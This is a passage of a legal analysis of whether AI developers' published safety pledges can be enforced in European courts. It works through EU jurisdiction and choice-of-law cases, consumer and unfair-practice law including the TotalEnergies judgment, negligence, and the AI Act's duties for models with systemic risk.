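In October 1999, Rudolf Gabriel of Vienna received several personal letters from Schlank & Schick, a German mail-order company. They gave him the impression that he had won 49,700 schillings, about €3,600, which he could claim if he ordered goods worth at least 200 schillings. Small print, some of it on the back, withdrew most of what the letters appeared to offer. Gabriel placed an order and received the goods but not the money.

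Austria has a statute much like § 661a BGB, and Gabriel wanted to sue under it there. The Court of Justice allowed this in its judgment of 11 July 2002. The company had made the prize conditional on an order, which linked the promise to the purchase, so the same court had to be able to hear disputes about both.

Petra Engler received a letter that did not require her to order anything. She ordered nothing, sent back the "payment notice" and asked for her prize. In *Petra Engler v Janus Versand GmbH* (2005), the Court held that her claim was contractual under the general contract rule, because the company had written to her personally to win her business and she had accepted its conditions. The claim did not fall under the consumer rules of the time because they covered contracts for goods or services, and she had not made such a contract.

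*Engler* matters for safety pledges because the Court did not require an exchange. In its view, a claim is contractual if it concerns an obligation that one person has freely assumed towards another. National judges must use this EU definition when they apply the regulation, even if their own law defines a contract differently.

Renate Ilsinger received the third letter, again from Schlank & Schick, in August 2002. The supposed prize was €20,000. She returned a coupon to claim it and said she had also placed a trial order, which the company denied. By then a regulation had replaced the treaty that applied in the earlier cases, and its consumer rules were broader.

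In its judgment of 14 May 2009, the Court of Justice accepted that the new rules can cover a contract under which only the trader owes anything and the consumer simply accepts. But the trader must have made a firm and sufficiently precise offer and clearly expressed its intention to be bound, in this case by declaring itself "unconditionally willing to pay the prize" to consumers who asked. Without that commitment, Ilsinger could sue at home only if she had actually placed an order. The Court left the Austrian judges to decide whether the company had committed itself.

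### Is a safety policy contractual in this sense?

The developer cannot object that nobody paid for its promise, because neither *Engler* nor *Ilsinger* required payment. It also cannot defeat jurisdiction simply by denying that a contract exists, because the Court has accepted since *Effer v Kantner* (1982) that a claimant can use the contract rule even when the parties dispute the contract's existence.

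But all three consumers had a letter addressed to them by name, and each answered it. The EU definition requires an obligation "towards another", so uncertainty about whom the sample clause addresses could hurt the claimant even before the judge considers the merits. In *Kolassa* (2015), Harald Kolassa, an Austrian, had bought investment certificates through an intermediary and sued their issuer, Barclays, partly over the prospectus. He had no contract with Barclays, and on the facts before it the Court found no obligation that the bank had freely assumed towards him. He could still sue in Austria in tort for losses that occurred directly in an Austrian bank account. Companies publish safety policies, like prospectuses, for anyone to read, so a claimant relying on one could face the same problem.

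A subscriber can make her claim more like Gabriel's if the developer displays the sample clause on the page where people sign up and pay. She can then argue that the promise and the subscription are linked. This is harder to argue if the policy is in a technical section of the website that few customers visit. Even with the clause on the sign-up page, her claim differs from Gabriel's, because he had to place an order to get his prize, whereas the developer promises its restraint even to people who never subscribe.

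A consumer association cannot rely on its members' right to sue in their home courts. The consumer rules protect only a private consumer who is personally a party to the case, as the Court of Justice repeated in *Gabriel*. The Paris association would have to use another jurisdiction rule.

### Suing a company outside the EU

Under the treaty that applied in Gabriel, a consumer who had contracted with an American company could rely on the European consumer rules only if the company had a branch or similar establishment in Europe. Article 18 of Brussels I bis drops this requirement and lets a consumer sue the other party to her contract in her home courts, wherever that party is domiciled.

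For most other claims against a company from outside the EU, article 6 of Brussels I bis leaves jurisdiction to national law. France and Germany have unusually broad rules for such cases.

Article 14 of the French Civil Code lets French claimants sue foreigners in France, even over obligations that arose abroad. The text refers to obligations towards a French person, but the courts apply it to almost every kind of claim. Organisations can use it too, so the Paris association could sue a Californian developer in France merely because the association is French. Under article 6(2) of Brussels I bis, foreigners who live in France can do the same. Claimants can give up this privilege, for instance by agreeing to use another country's courts.

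Under § 23 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, a claimant can sue a defendant that has no domicile in Germany in a district where the defendant has assets. A debt counts as an asset where the debtor lives, so fees that a German customer owes the developer might be enough. Since 1991, the Federal Court of Justice has also required the dispute to have a sufficient connection with Germany. A user who lives in Berlin and complains about a model on sale there should be able to show that connection.

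Section 23 covers only claims about economic interests. A subscriber who demands performance of a paid contract has such a claim, but someone who has never been a customer and wants to be safer from biological weapons may not. She could try the German rule on torts instead.

Neither article 14 nor § 23 applies against a defendant domiciled in the EU, so the Paris association can sue the Californian parent company in France more easily than its Irish subsidiary.

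### The law of the promisor's home

The judge must next identify the governing law. Rome I applies to "contractual obligations", and under its recitals its scope should be consistent with the rules on jurisdiction. The Court of Justice has used the same definition for both, so a unilateral promise that is contractual under *Engler* should normally come under Rome I. *Promise, Unilateral* explains that the Principles of European Contract Law similarly include such promises in a very wide idea of contract.

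In a staff document from January 2025, the European Commission reported that two member states found it unclear whether Rome II covers a "public promise" that is neither a contract nor a tort. It also listed announcements of promotional prizes among the claims that scholars have trouble classifying. The Commission noted an argument that case law should resolve such doubts. If a public promise fell outside both Rome I and Rome II, each court would have to use its own country's rules to determine the governing law.

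If Rome I applies, the parties can choose the governing law under article 3. If they have not chosen one, article 4 determines it. For most contracts, this is the law of the home country of the party whose performance distinguishes the contract from other kinds. In a sale, that party is the seller, because paying a price is much the same in every contract. When a promise requires nothing in return, only the promisor performs, so the law of the promisor's home country applies. For a company, that is the country where it has its central administration.

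A promise by OpenAI or Anthropic, both run from San Francisco, would therefore normally come under Californian law. An Irish company's promise would come under Irish law, and a promise by London-based Google DeepMind could come under English law. Under article 2 of Rome I, judges must apply whichever country's law the rules identify, even if that country is outside the EU or has a common-law system.

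Under article 10, the law that would govern the contract if it were valid also decides whether it is valid. A judge in Berlin would therefore use Californian law to decide whether the promise needs consideration and, if so, whether anyone gave it. German judges have to find out the content of foreign law themselves and often commission an expert opinion. Here, the expert would probably report that the sample clause lacks consideration and that the user did not rely on it in the way promissory estoppel requires. The result would be much the same under Irish or English law.

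This is fair to the developer in one respect, since a company that publishes one policy for readers in more than a hundred countries can reasonably want one law to govern it. But the company also uses the policy to win customers in Europe, while benefiting from a legal system that rarely enforces such promises.

The claimant could contest the use of Californian law in two ways. Article 4(3) lets a judge apply another country's law if the case is "manifestly more closely connected" with it. A worldwide pledge about a model trained in America is not obviously closer to Germany, but a promise made specifically to Bavarian hospitals would be. She could also argue that the Californian rule offends German public policy, but this would almost certainly fail because German law generally requires acceptance and would not enforce the sample clause either.

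A developer that wanted its pledge to bind could solve the problem by adding a sentence that chooses Belgian law. That would make the binding version of the sample clause more credible, because article 5.125 of the Belgian code recognises binding unilateral promises.

### When the consumer's own law applies

Article 6 of Rome I makes an exception for consumers. If a trader directs its business to the consumer's country, the law of that country governs their contract. The trader can choose a different law, but the consumer keeps the mandatory protections of her own country's law. The rules on where consumers can sue are similar, so a consumer's local court will usually apply local law. The Max Planck encyclopedia's entry *Consumer Contracts (PIL)* calls this desirable because consumer claims are usually small.

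Article 6 replaces Californian law with German law for the user in Berlin. If the safety policy is part of her subscription, she can then rely on the German rules on standard terms. The change does not help her enforce a promise she never accepted, because German law recognises such promises only in the listed exceptions.

A subscriber in Brussels has a more favourable home law, since Belgian law can bind a promisor without acceptance, but she may have to prove that she accepted the promise before that law applies. Article 6 covers a contract that a consumer has "concluded" with a trader, and *Ilsinger* interpreted the same words in the rules on jurisdiction as requiring a firm offer and at least an acceptance. If she cannot prove acceptance, article 4 leads back to California law.

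She might avoid this by arguing that the promise is tied to her subscription, as Gabriel's prize was tied to his order. No court has decided whether this reasoning extends to a safety policy, but the argument is the most plausible way to apply the Belgian rule to an American developer.

### Claims that do not depend on a promise

Under article 4 of the EU's Rome II Regulation, the law of the country where the damage occurs usually governs a tort claim, even if the defendant acted elsewhere. If a criminal in Lyon used the model to poison someone there, French law would govern the victim's claim against the developer. She could then invoke the French rule that lets outsiders sue in tort when a breach of contract harms them. But the judge would apply the law governing the subscriber's contract to decide whether the developer had breached it.

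A German hospital patient's position is less certain. According to the European Commission, scholars also dispute how to classify claims based on the German contract with protective effect for third parties.

Article 6 of Rome II gives the association an advantage in unfair competition claims, because it applies the law of the country where the conduct affects competition or consumers' collective interests. In a case that an Austrian consumer association brought against Amazon, the Court of Justice held that this meant the country where the consumers targeted by the company lived. French law would therefore govern a claim that a safety policy written in San Francisco misled French consumers, while Californian law would govern a claim to enforce the same policy as a promise.

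### Whose contract is it?

Europeans who use American models often have no contract with the company that wrote the safety policy. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, users who live in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) contract with OpenAI Ireland Ltd, registered in Dublin. The law of the user's country of residence governs the terms, and either side can sue in the user's local courts. The terms therefore give a consumer in Berlin roughly what article 18 of the Brussels I Recast Regulation and article 6 of the Rome I Regulation would have given her anyway.

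Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which took effect on 28 September 2025, named Anthropic Ireland, Limited as the other party for the same group of users. It stated that the company's affiliates, which include the American parent, "are not contracting parties".

This leaves a claimant with an awkward choice of defendant. The Irish company has a contract with her and is easy to sue, but its parent made the promise and controls the model, including the training and release decisions the safety policy describes. She has no contract with the parent. She can respond that German law interprets a statement as a reasonable reader would, and that such a reader, seeing "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" on both the policy and the subscription page, would not wonder which company in the group is speaking. That might persuade a judge that the subsidiary adopted the policy, especially if it cites the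 policy on its sales pages.

OpenAI's terms make this harder because they list the key documents that form part of the contract, including the usage policies and brand guidelines, but not the Preparedness Framework. But the terms do commit OpenAI Ireland to provide its services with "reasonable skill and care". A subscriber could use the framework as evidence of what careful conduct means at OpenAI, without having to show that it was a promise.

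Commercial users of these services have less protection. An addendum to the same terms applies Californian law and requires all claims to be brought in the courts of San Francisco. It also limits OpenAI's total liability, as far as the law allows, to $100 or the previous twelve months' fees, whichever is greater. Companies that buy the business products have separate terms. Those based in the European Economic Area enter into at least the *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) with OpenAI's Irish subsidiary.

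Californian law could help the hospital software company that built its product around the pledge, because Californian courts recognise the American version of promissory estoppel, the company's best argument. But if the cap in the addendum applied, the company could normally recover no more than its last twelve months' fees, which might be far less than it had spent building the product.

### Three defendants

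Suppose a developer in California, its Irish subsidiary, and Paris-based Mistral have each published the sample clause and then broken it. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. The table applies if the companies' terms do not choose a different court or law.

| | Californian developer | Irish subsidiary | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a subscriber sue in Berlin? | Yes, if her contract is with the developer; otherwise perhaps under § 23 | Yes | Yes |
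| Law governing her subscription | German | German | German |
| Can the association sue in Paris on the promise? | Yes, under article 14 | Probably not; it must go to Ireland | Yes, in Mistral's home courts |
| Law governing the promise by itself | Californian | Irish | French |

The Californian developer is the obvious defendant because it decided to release the model. The association can sue it in a French court, but the judge would apply Californian law to the promise, so French scholarship on article 1100-1 would be irrelevant and the claim would probably fail.

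The Irish subsidiary is the best defendant for the subscriber if she can show that the policy is part of her contract. It supplies the service in Europe, so a German judge could order it to suspend her access to the model, or all German users' access if her right extends that far. She does not need to prove that the subsidiary controls development in San Francisco. The association has little to gain from suing the subsidiary on the promise, because the association would have to argue the case in Dublin under a law that requires consideration.

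Mistral is the only one of the three whose promise a judge would normally test under French law. The association could sue in Paris and argue under articles 1100 and 1100-1, but it would still have to identify the person to whom Mistral owed the duty. Someone in Berlin who had never subscribed could sue in Paris on the same basis. If she relied only on the promise, she would have a better chance under French law than a subscriber has under German law.

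The rules therefore expose a French company such as Mistral to a claim that its American competitors largely escape, even if they all publish the same policy and sell to the same European customers. Mistral might see this as a reason to promise less, while customers who care about enforceability might trust its promises more.

### Enforcing the judgment

Brussels I bis makes judgments easy to enforce across the EU. A German or French judgment is enforceable in Ireland without a separate procedure to approve it. An Irish judge cannot refuse enforcement on the ground that the French court took the case under article 14, an unusual basis for jurisdiction. A claimant with a money judgment against the Californian parent could therefore enforce it against the parent's property in Ireland, including its shares in the subsidiary.

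A claimant who needs a Californian court to enforce a European judgment faces more obstacles. California's statute on foreign judgments covers awards of money, but not fines or other penalties. It does not cover an order to withdraw a model, and American courts seldom enforce foreign injunctions. The statute would also exclude the fine that a German court imposes for disobeying an order, because the fine punishes the company and goes to the state.

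The French *astreinte*, which goes to the claimant, has a better chance of being enforced. In *de Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2016), a French owner of rights in photographs of Picasso's works wanted to enforce an *astreinte* of €2 million against an American publisher. The federal appeals court for California held that this award was not a fine or penalty under the statute. Other French awards might be treated differently, since the classification depends on the purpose of the particular payment.

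The developer could also object that the European court lacked proper jurisdiction over it. The claimant's French nationality alone would not satisfy an American judge, who would give more weight to the developer's sale in France of the model at issue. The claimant may never need to go to court in California to enforce an order limited to Europe, because the Irish subsidiary provides the service and has its own assets and customers in Europe.

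## Can European law enforce the pledge without treating it as a promise?

To enforce the sample clause as a promise, the user in Berlin needs a contract, and the association in Paris has to show to whom the developer owed its restraint. Three other legal routes avoid these requirements. A consumer-law claim depends on whether a company's statements deceived its customers, and a fault claim depends on whether the company was careless. The EU AI Act imposes duties on developers whether or not they have promised anything.

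### Breaking a code of conduct

The European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC* (2005), usually called the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, prohibits misleading commercial practices in every member state. Article 6(2)(b) deals with companies that break a code of conduct. A breach is misleading if:

- the trader undertook to follow the code;
- the commitment "is not aspirational but is firm and is capable of being verified";
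- the trader indicated in a commercial practice, such as an advertisement, that the code bound it; and
- the breach is likely to lead an average consumer to make a purchasing decision that they would not otherwise have made.

No one needs to have paid for the commitment or accepted it. The sample clause easily passes the second test, because it is firm and an expert can check it. OpenAI's condition that it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks is harder to verify, and the goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap are plainly aspirational.

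It is less clear whether one company's own policy counts as a code of conduct. The consolidated text of September 2026 (European Union, 2026) defines a code as an agreement or set of rules, not imposed by law, which "defines the behaviour of traders who undertake to be bound by the code". A developer could argue that this describes an industry code that several companies join, not rules that one company writes for itself.

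The claimant can reply that, under the same directive, a "code owner" can be a single trader. This is inconclusive, because a single trader can also write a code for others to sign, as a supermarket might for its suppliers. The European Commission's 2016 guidance gives the claimant some support, because it warned companies that even their internal codes were relevant, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission issues updated guidance* (2016). But the Commission replaced that guidance in 2021, and its guidance does not bind the courts.

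Joint pledges fit the definition better. If a company advertised that it had signed the White House accord and then failed to hire an external auditor by the deadline, a claimant could point to several traders, a common set of rules and an easily verified breach.

The claimant may not need a code. Article 6(1) prohibits false or deceptive statements about matters including the extent of a trader's commitments. A statement about future conduct is not false merely because the company later changes its mind. But a developer that releases its model and leaves the sample clause on its website is giving new customers a false account of how it behaves.

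### The judgment against TotalEnergies

A French climate case is a good guide to how a court might apply these rules to a public pledge. In May 2021, the oil company Total renamed itself TotalEnergies and launched a large publicity campaign. In March 2022, Greenpeace France, Friends of the Earth France and Notre Affaire à Tous sued the company and its French electricity and gas subsidiary.

The three associations objected to three sets of claims by the group. The first was that it had an "ambition" to be carbon neutral by 2050 and to become a major player in the energy transition. The second was that fossil gas was cheap and an essential complement to renewable energy. The third was that biofuels reduced carbon dioxide emissions by at least half compared with fossil fuels.

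On 23 October 2025 the Paris Judicial Court (2025) found that three of the 44 communications were misleading. It rejected the challenges to the other 41 for one of two reasons.

| Subject | Communications | Did not contain the disputed claims | Contained them but were not commercial | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon neutrality and energy transition | 30 | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| Fossil gas | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
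| Biofuels | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The directive covers only communications directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. The judges treated most of the campaign as institutional communication, meaning information about the company and its strategy. This included a manifesto on the parent company's website about the new name, posts about its climate reports and a reply to critics of two oil projects.

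All three misleading texts were on the subsidiary's sales website. One appeared on a page headed "The 5 good reasons to choose us", where customers could also subscribe by phone.

The judges rejected the companies' argument that an ambition is only a wish, because consumers would see no difference between an ambition and a commitment. They also held that consumers would understand "carbon neutrality" in the sense of the Paris Agreement. The three texts did not mention that TotalEnergies had its own scenario, in which it continued to invest in oil and gas against the recommendations of scientific studies aligned with that agreement. The judges declined to assess the scenario itself, but ruled against the companies because customers could wrongly believe that buying the group's energy meant supporting what scientists recommended.

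The companies also submitted a survey in which French consumers named price as the decisive factor in choosing energy. The judges accepted that price still guided the choice, but found that environmental qualities increasingly influenced it. They did not ask for proof that any particular customer had chosen TotalEnergies because of the texts.

They ordered the companies to:

- remove the one text that was still online within a month, or pay €10,000 for each day of delay, for up to 180 days;
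- display a link to the decision on the home page of the sales website for 180 days; and
- pay each association €8,000 in damages, and €15,000 between them for legal costs.

The associations had also asked for newspaper notices and compulsory warnings about fossil fuels in future publicity. The judges refused both and rejected an alternative claim based on ecological damage. The next day, TotalEnergies (2025) announced that neither company would appeal and that it would replace the three texts with a factual description of its achievements.

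This is a first-instance judgment, so other courts do not have to follow it. But the Amsterdam District Court made a similar ruling in 2024 against the airline KLM over its "Fly Responsibly" claims about carbon offsetting, according to Columbia Law School's *Greenwashing on Trial*.

### Is a safety policy advertising?

A safety policy seems to belong with the institutional communications. It is a long technical document without prices or offers, and many of its readers are regulators, researchers and investors. If the sample clause appears only in the policy, a French judge would probably treat the clause like TotalEnergies' manifesto and dismiss the claim.

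The Paris Judicial Court, however, examined each text separately and noted that publication on the parent's non-commercial website did not in itself put a text outside the directive's scope. A developer that repeats the clause on its subscription page, or lists its safety policy among the reasons to buy, is using the pledge to sell a product. The same is arguably true of an announcement that praises a new model's safeguards and links to a page where readers can start using the model.

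Some lawyers would define commercial practices more broadly. Chiari (2017), in *Is Corporate Social Responsibility So Soft?*, argued that companies' statements about their social responsibility can be commercial practices, because companies promote their products partly by building a good reputation. He cited a 2010 decision in which the Berlin District Court applied the rules to a nuclear operator that had published a comparison of its carbon dioxide emissions with those of a wind turbine. On that approach, a developer that publishes its policy to win public trust faces a greater legal risk.

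The policy can also matter if it is purely institutional. Osborne Clarke's *Communication on carbon neutrality ambitions Challenges and risk* (2025) points out that the judges in the TotalEnergies case relied on a report by the company's board to work out what the sales texts meant. If a developer's sales page says only that the company "releases models responsibly", a judge could use the safety policy to interpret that phrase, and then compare the policy with what the company did.

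Soft wording therefore protects a developer less in consumer law than in contract law. A developer that writes "We aim not to release" has a good defence to a claim for breach of promise. But if the phrase is on a sales page, a judge who follows the Paris decision could find that customers would read it as a commitment. Reservations also have to be where customers can see them. A footnote on page 12 of the policy might defeat a contract claim, but it would do much less to correct a simple assurance on the subscription page.

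The claimant would still have to show that the pledge could influence an average consumer. Chiari cited surveys in which about 90% of people said they would consider a company's social responsibility when buying something, but fewer do so in practice. A developer could argue that people choose a chatbot for its price and abilities, and that hardly anyone compares biological misuse filters. The Paris judges accepted a similar point about energy prices but did not treat it as decisive.

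Environmental claims now face stricter rules than AI safety claims. According to the European Commission, Directive 2024/825 has applied since 27 September 2026. It covers claims about a company's future environmental performance, such as an advertised plan to cut its data centres' emissions by 2040. A company making such a claim must have clear and verifiable commitments, set out in a detailed plan that an independent expert regularly checks. No equivalent rule covers claims about AI safety, such as an advertised plan to prevent biological attacks.

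### Who can use consumer law, and what do they get?

Consumer law suits the Paris association much better than the promise doctrines did. If the association has the official approval that French law requires for such claims, it can ask a judge to stop a misleading practice without being anyone's creditor. It does not have to prove that anyone lost money or that the developer intended to deceive. Under article 12 of the directive, the judge can also require the developer to prove that its factual claims are accurate. That would help because only the developer has the evidence about the filters.

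French law would govern this claim, unlike a claim on the promise itself. The parent and the subsidiary could also be liable together. In the TotalEnergies case, neither company disputed that it had taken part, and the judges held both liable for texts on the subsidiary's website.

In Germany, competitors can ask for an injunction too, so a rival that lost customers while it finished its own filters has a better claim here than in tort. Since 2022, German consumers have been able to claim damages if a deliberate or negligent deception led them to make a purchase. The user in Berlin could use this rule, but her loss is unlikely to exceed a few months' subscription fees. In large cross-border cases, authorities can impose much larger fines, because member states must set the maximum at 4% or more of the trader's turnover in the countries concerned.

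The European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC* (2005) requires member states to let courts or authorities stop the misleading practice. The main drawback for anyone worried about the model is that the developer can comply by deleting the claim and keeping the model on sale, instead of finishing its filters.

In April 2010 Hamburg's consumer association sued the supermarket chain Lidl, which had advertised its membership of a programme for fair working conditions. The association alleged that factories making Lidl's clothes in Bangladesh did not respect workers' rights. According to Grabosch's *Die Rezeption des Völkerrechts durch die deutschen Zivilgerichte*, Lidl soon agreed to stop advertising its compliance with social standards. The settlement protected German shoppers from a misleading claim but did not require better conditions in the factories.

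A ruling could still put pressure on a developer. The developer might find posting a notice on its home page about its misleading safety claims more damaging than a month's delay, especially if it sells to hospitals or banks. But the association would be relying on the company's concern for its reputation, because the judge would not have ordered the company to keep its pledge.

### What subscribers may reasonably expect

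Directive 2019/770, on contracts for digital content and digital services, can bring a public statement into a consumer's contract. Under article 8, a digital service must have the qualities and performance, including security, that a consumer may reasonably expect. Public statements by the seller or by companies further up the supply chain count towards those expectations.

This could help the user in Berlin if her contract is with the Irish subsidiary rather than the parent that wrote the policy. Under article 8, she can argue that the parent supplies the model that the subsidiary sells, so the parent's public statements affect what the subsidiary must deliver. She does not have to prove that either company intended to be bound, or that her terms of service mention the policy. The rules also cover many users who provide personal data instead of paying.

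The subsidiary can defend itself by showing that it did not know of the statement and could not reasonably have known, that someone had corrected the statement in a way comparable to how it was made before she subscribed, or that the statement could not have influenced her decision. The first defence has no realistic chance of working for a subsidiary that sells the parent's flagship product. The third will work against many users, since few people read safety policies before subscribing.

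A more basic problem is that the filters in the sample clause may not be a quality of her service. They are meant to stop other people from making weapons, and her subscription works just as well without them. "Security" in article 8 probably means the security of the service she uses, not public safety in general.

The directive suits pledges that protect the user herself. Suppose a developer announces that its AI agent will always ask before spending a customer's money, and then sells an agent that sometimes doesn't. The customer can demand that the company fix the agent. If it doesn't, she can generally ask for a price reduction or end the contract. For a service supplied over time, the company normally has to prove that the service was as it should have been.

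### When a company's own rules define proper care

A person harmed by a model can also use the developer's policy as evidence that the developer was careless. The leading French example is the case of the oil tanker *Erika*, which broke up off Brittany in December 1999 and polluted a long stretch of the coast.

Total did not own the *Erika*, but it had a voluntary vetting programme for inspecting tankers before its group chartered them. It had approved the ship, which was almost 25 years old. French judges found that Total had carried out the inspection negligently. On 25 September 2012 the criminal chamber of the Cour de cassation upheld Total's conviction for pollution. It also held the company liable to the victims, reversing the Paris Court of Appeal on that point. An international convention normally protected charterers from such claims, but the judges found that Total had acted recklessly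 and so had lost that protection.

The programme's voluntary nature did not help Total. By deciding to inspect ships, it had taken on some control over which ones carried its cargo, and the judges expected it to inspect them properly. A victim of a biological attack could make a similar argument against a developer that chose to test its model, found that it exceeded the High threshold, and released it without the protections its own policy called for. After those test results, the developer could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen the danger.

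The analogy is imperfect because Total was convicted under a statute on marine pollution, and the ship's condition directly caused the spill. A poisoner who uses an AI model acts deliberately, so the victim would find it harder to prove that the missing filters caused her injury.

German judges also use private rules to decide what care a person should have taken. For instance, they have relied on the International Ski Federation's rules of conduct to judge skiers who had never signed them. Grabosch notes that legal scholars support a similar use of international standards for companies. He thinks how widely people accept a standard matters more than whether it is formally binding.

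In a 1980 case about asbestos imported from South Korea, Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered an international convention on cancer risks at work. It found that selling the imports did not breach proper business standards, partly because the convention was recent and only 15 states had ratified it. A claimant against an AI developer would therefore do well to cite more than one policy. Most of the policies METR surveyed include conditions for holding back a release, which is fairly good evidence of what careful developers do, though the companies set them in different ways.

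A judge does not have to accept a company's own rules as the measure of care. This answers the objection that this use of safety policies punishes ambitious companies, since a claimant can quote a developer's strict rules against it but has nothing to quote against a less careful competitor that wrote none. A developer without a policy could still be negligent because it lacked precautions that most of its competitors considered necessary. If a developer departed from an unusually strict policy, it could explain why its conduct was still reasonable.

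Claims for fault usually come too late to prevent the harm. A revised EU directive on product liability will make some claims easier for products put on the market after 9 December 2026, because it covers software and does not require proof of fault. But it also compensates people only after a defective product has harmed them.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, an EU regulation adopted in 2024, applies to developers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based. A Californian developer cannot avoid it by choosing Californian law or by selling through an Irish subsidiary.

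Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", meaning risks from the most capable models that could affect the EU on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic. Under article 55, its developer must:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
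- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities; and
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

Article 55 does not mention safety policies. The details are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. A developer that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that does not sign has to show this another way.

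The Code's chapter on safety and security turns the safety policy into a regulatory document. Signatories must write a framework and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes measure 4.1, which requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must also implement the framework, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They can revise the framework, but must explain the changes and send the new version to the AI Office.

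Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but still has to comply with the AI Act.

Suppose the developer in the sample case signed the Code and included the sample clause in its framework. It failed to carry out the framework when it released the model without the filters. That breaches the Code but does not automatically breach the Act, because the Commission would have to find that the developer had not done enough to reduce systemic risk. The developer could argue that other safeguards were sufficient, but its own test results and list of the protections it thought necessary would make that hard to argue.

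The AI Act requires the developer to reduce systemic risks whatever its policy says, so publishing a weaker policy after the release would not help the developer much and could even become evidence against it.

### The Commission's powers

Developers have had to comply with these rules since 2 August 2025, but the Act lets the Commission enforce them only from 2 August 2026. For models that were already on the market when the rules began to apply, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

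The Commission can now demand documents and evaluate a model itself or with the help of independent experts. If an evaluation raises serious concerns about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

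Article 93 allows something similar to a binding unilateral promise. Before requiring measures, the Commission can open a dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding by a formal decision and close the matter. If a version of the sample clause were made binding this way, its force would come from the Commission's decision, so it would not need a promisee, consideration or special wording. The developer could no longer drop it by posting a new policy.

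Private parties have a smaller role. The user in Berlin can write to the AI Office but cannot make it act. The hospital software company is in a slightly better position, because businesses that build AI systems on a general-purpose model have a right to submit a reasoned complaint about the model's developer.

The Paris association may be able to sue under the AI Act, which is on the list of EU laws that designated consumer organisations can enforce through representative actions, or lawsuits on behalf of consumers as a group. If the association is designated, it could ask for an order against a breach that threatens consumers' collective interests. The developer would object that article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The association could reply that article 88 divides work between public authorities and does not exclude private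 lawsuits. Both readings are plausible.

### Comparing the routes

| Route | Who can use it | What they must prove | What they can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | The promisee | A binding promise made to them, and its breach | An order to keep the promise, or damages |
| Misleading practices | Consumer associations and authorities; competitors in some countries; consumers for their own losses | A misleading statement connected with sales, likely to influence consumers | An end to the statement, fines or modest compensation |
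| Digital services | Consumers with a contract | A service that falls short of reasonable expectations | A repaired service, a lower price or an end to the contract |
| Fault | People who have suffered harm | Carelessness, harm and a causal link | Compensation |
| AI Act | The Commission, and perhaps consumer associations | A breach of the Act's duties | Safeguards, withdrawal of the model or fines |

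### Is there anything left for promises to do?

A sceptic could conclude from this comparison that the promise doctrines now have little practical importance. The user in Berlin wants a dangerous model kept off the market until its filters are ready. The Commission can order that for the whole EU, and it has access to the developer's records and to technical experts. It does not have to worry about acceptance, Californian contract law or the cost of an unjustified injunction.

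This view is largely right for the sample clause, which concerns the biological risk of a model on sale in Europe. Article 55 covers that kind of risk. A claim based on the promise would probably fail in both Berlin and Paris, so neither claimant would lose much by relying on the Commission instead.

Defenders of the promise doctrines can reply that the Commission chooses its own cases. It may have too few staff, or hesitate to confront an American company during a trade dispute. Its powers are only four months old, so there is little evidence yet of how firmly it will use them. A subscriber with a contractual right can go to court without waiting for a regulator. This is a good argument for giving people such rights, but it does not help most readers of a safety policy, who have none.

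Developers also make promises that go further than the AI Act, such as Anthropic's promise about non-disparagement terms, the promise of external auditors in the White House accord, and Anthropic's old commitment to pause training, which could have applied to a model the company never intended to sell. The Act mainly covers models on the EU market. Signatories to the Code agree to manage some risks during development, but the Commission may have no authority over a model that a company uses only inside its laboratory in California.

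In these cases a binding promise to specific people, such as employees or subscribers, could add something regulation does not. The promise doctrines are therefore most useful to a developer that wants to commit itself to more than the law requires, and least useful against one that does not want to be bound.

Regulation may weaken a claim based on the promise. A developer that signed the Code can argue that it wrote its framework to satisfy the AI Office, not to give rights to the public. In Belgium, a unilateral undertaking cannot duplicate an existing duty, so a judge could decide that the sample clause creates no new obligation if the AI Act already prohibits the release.
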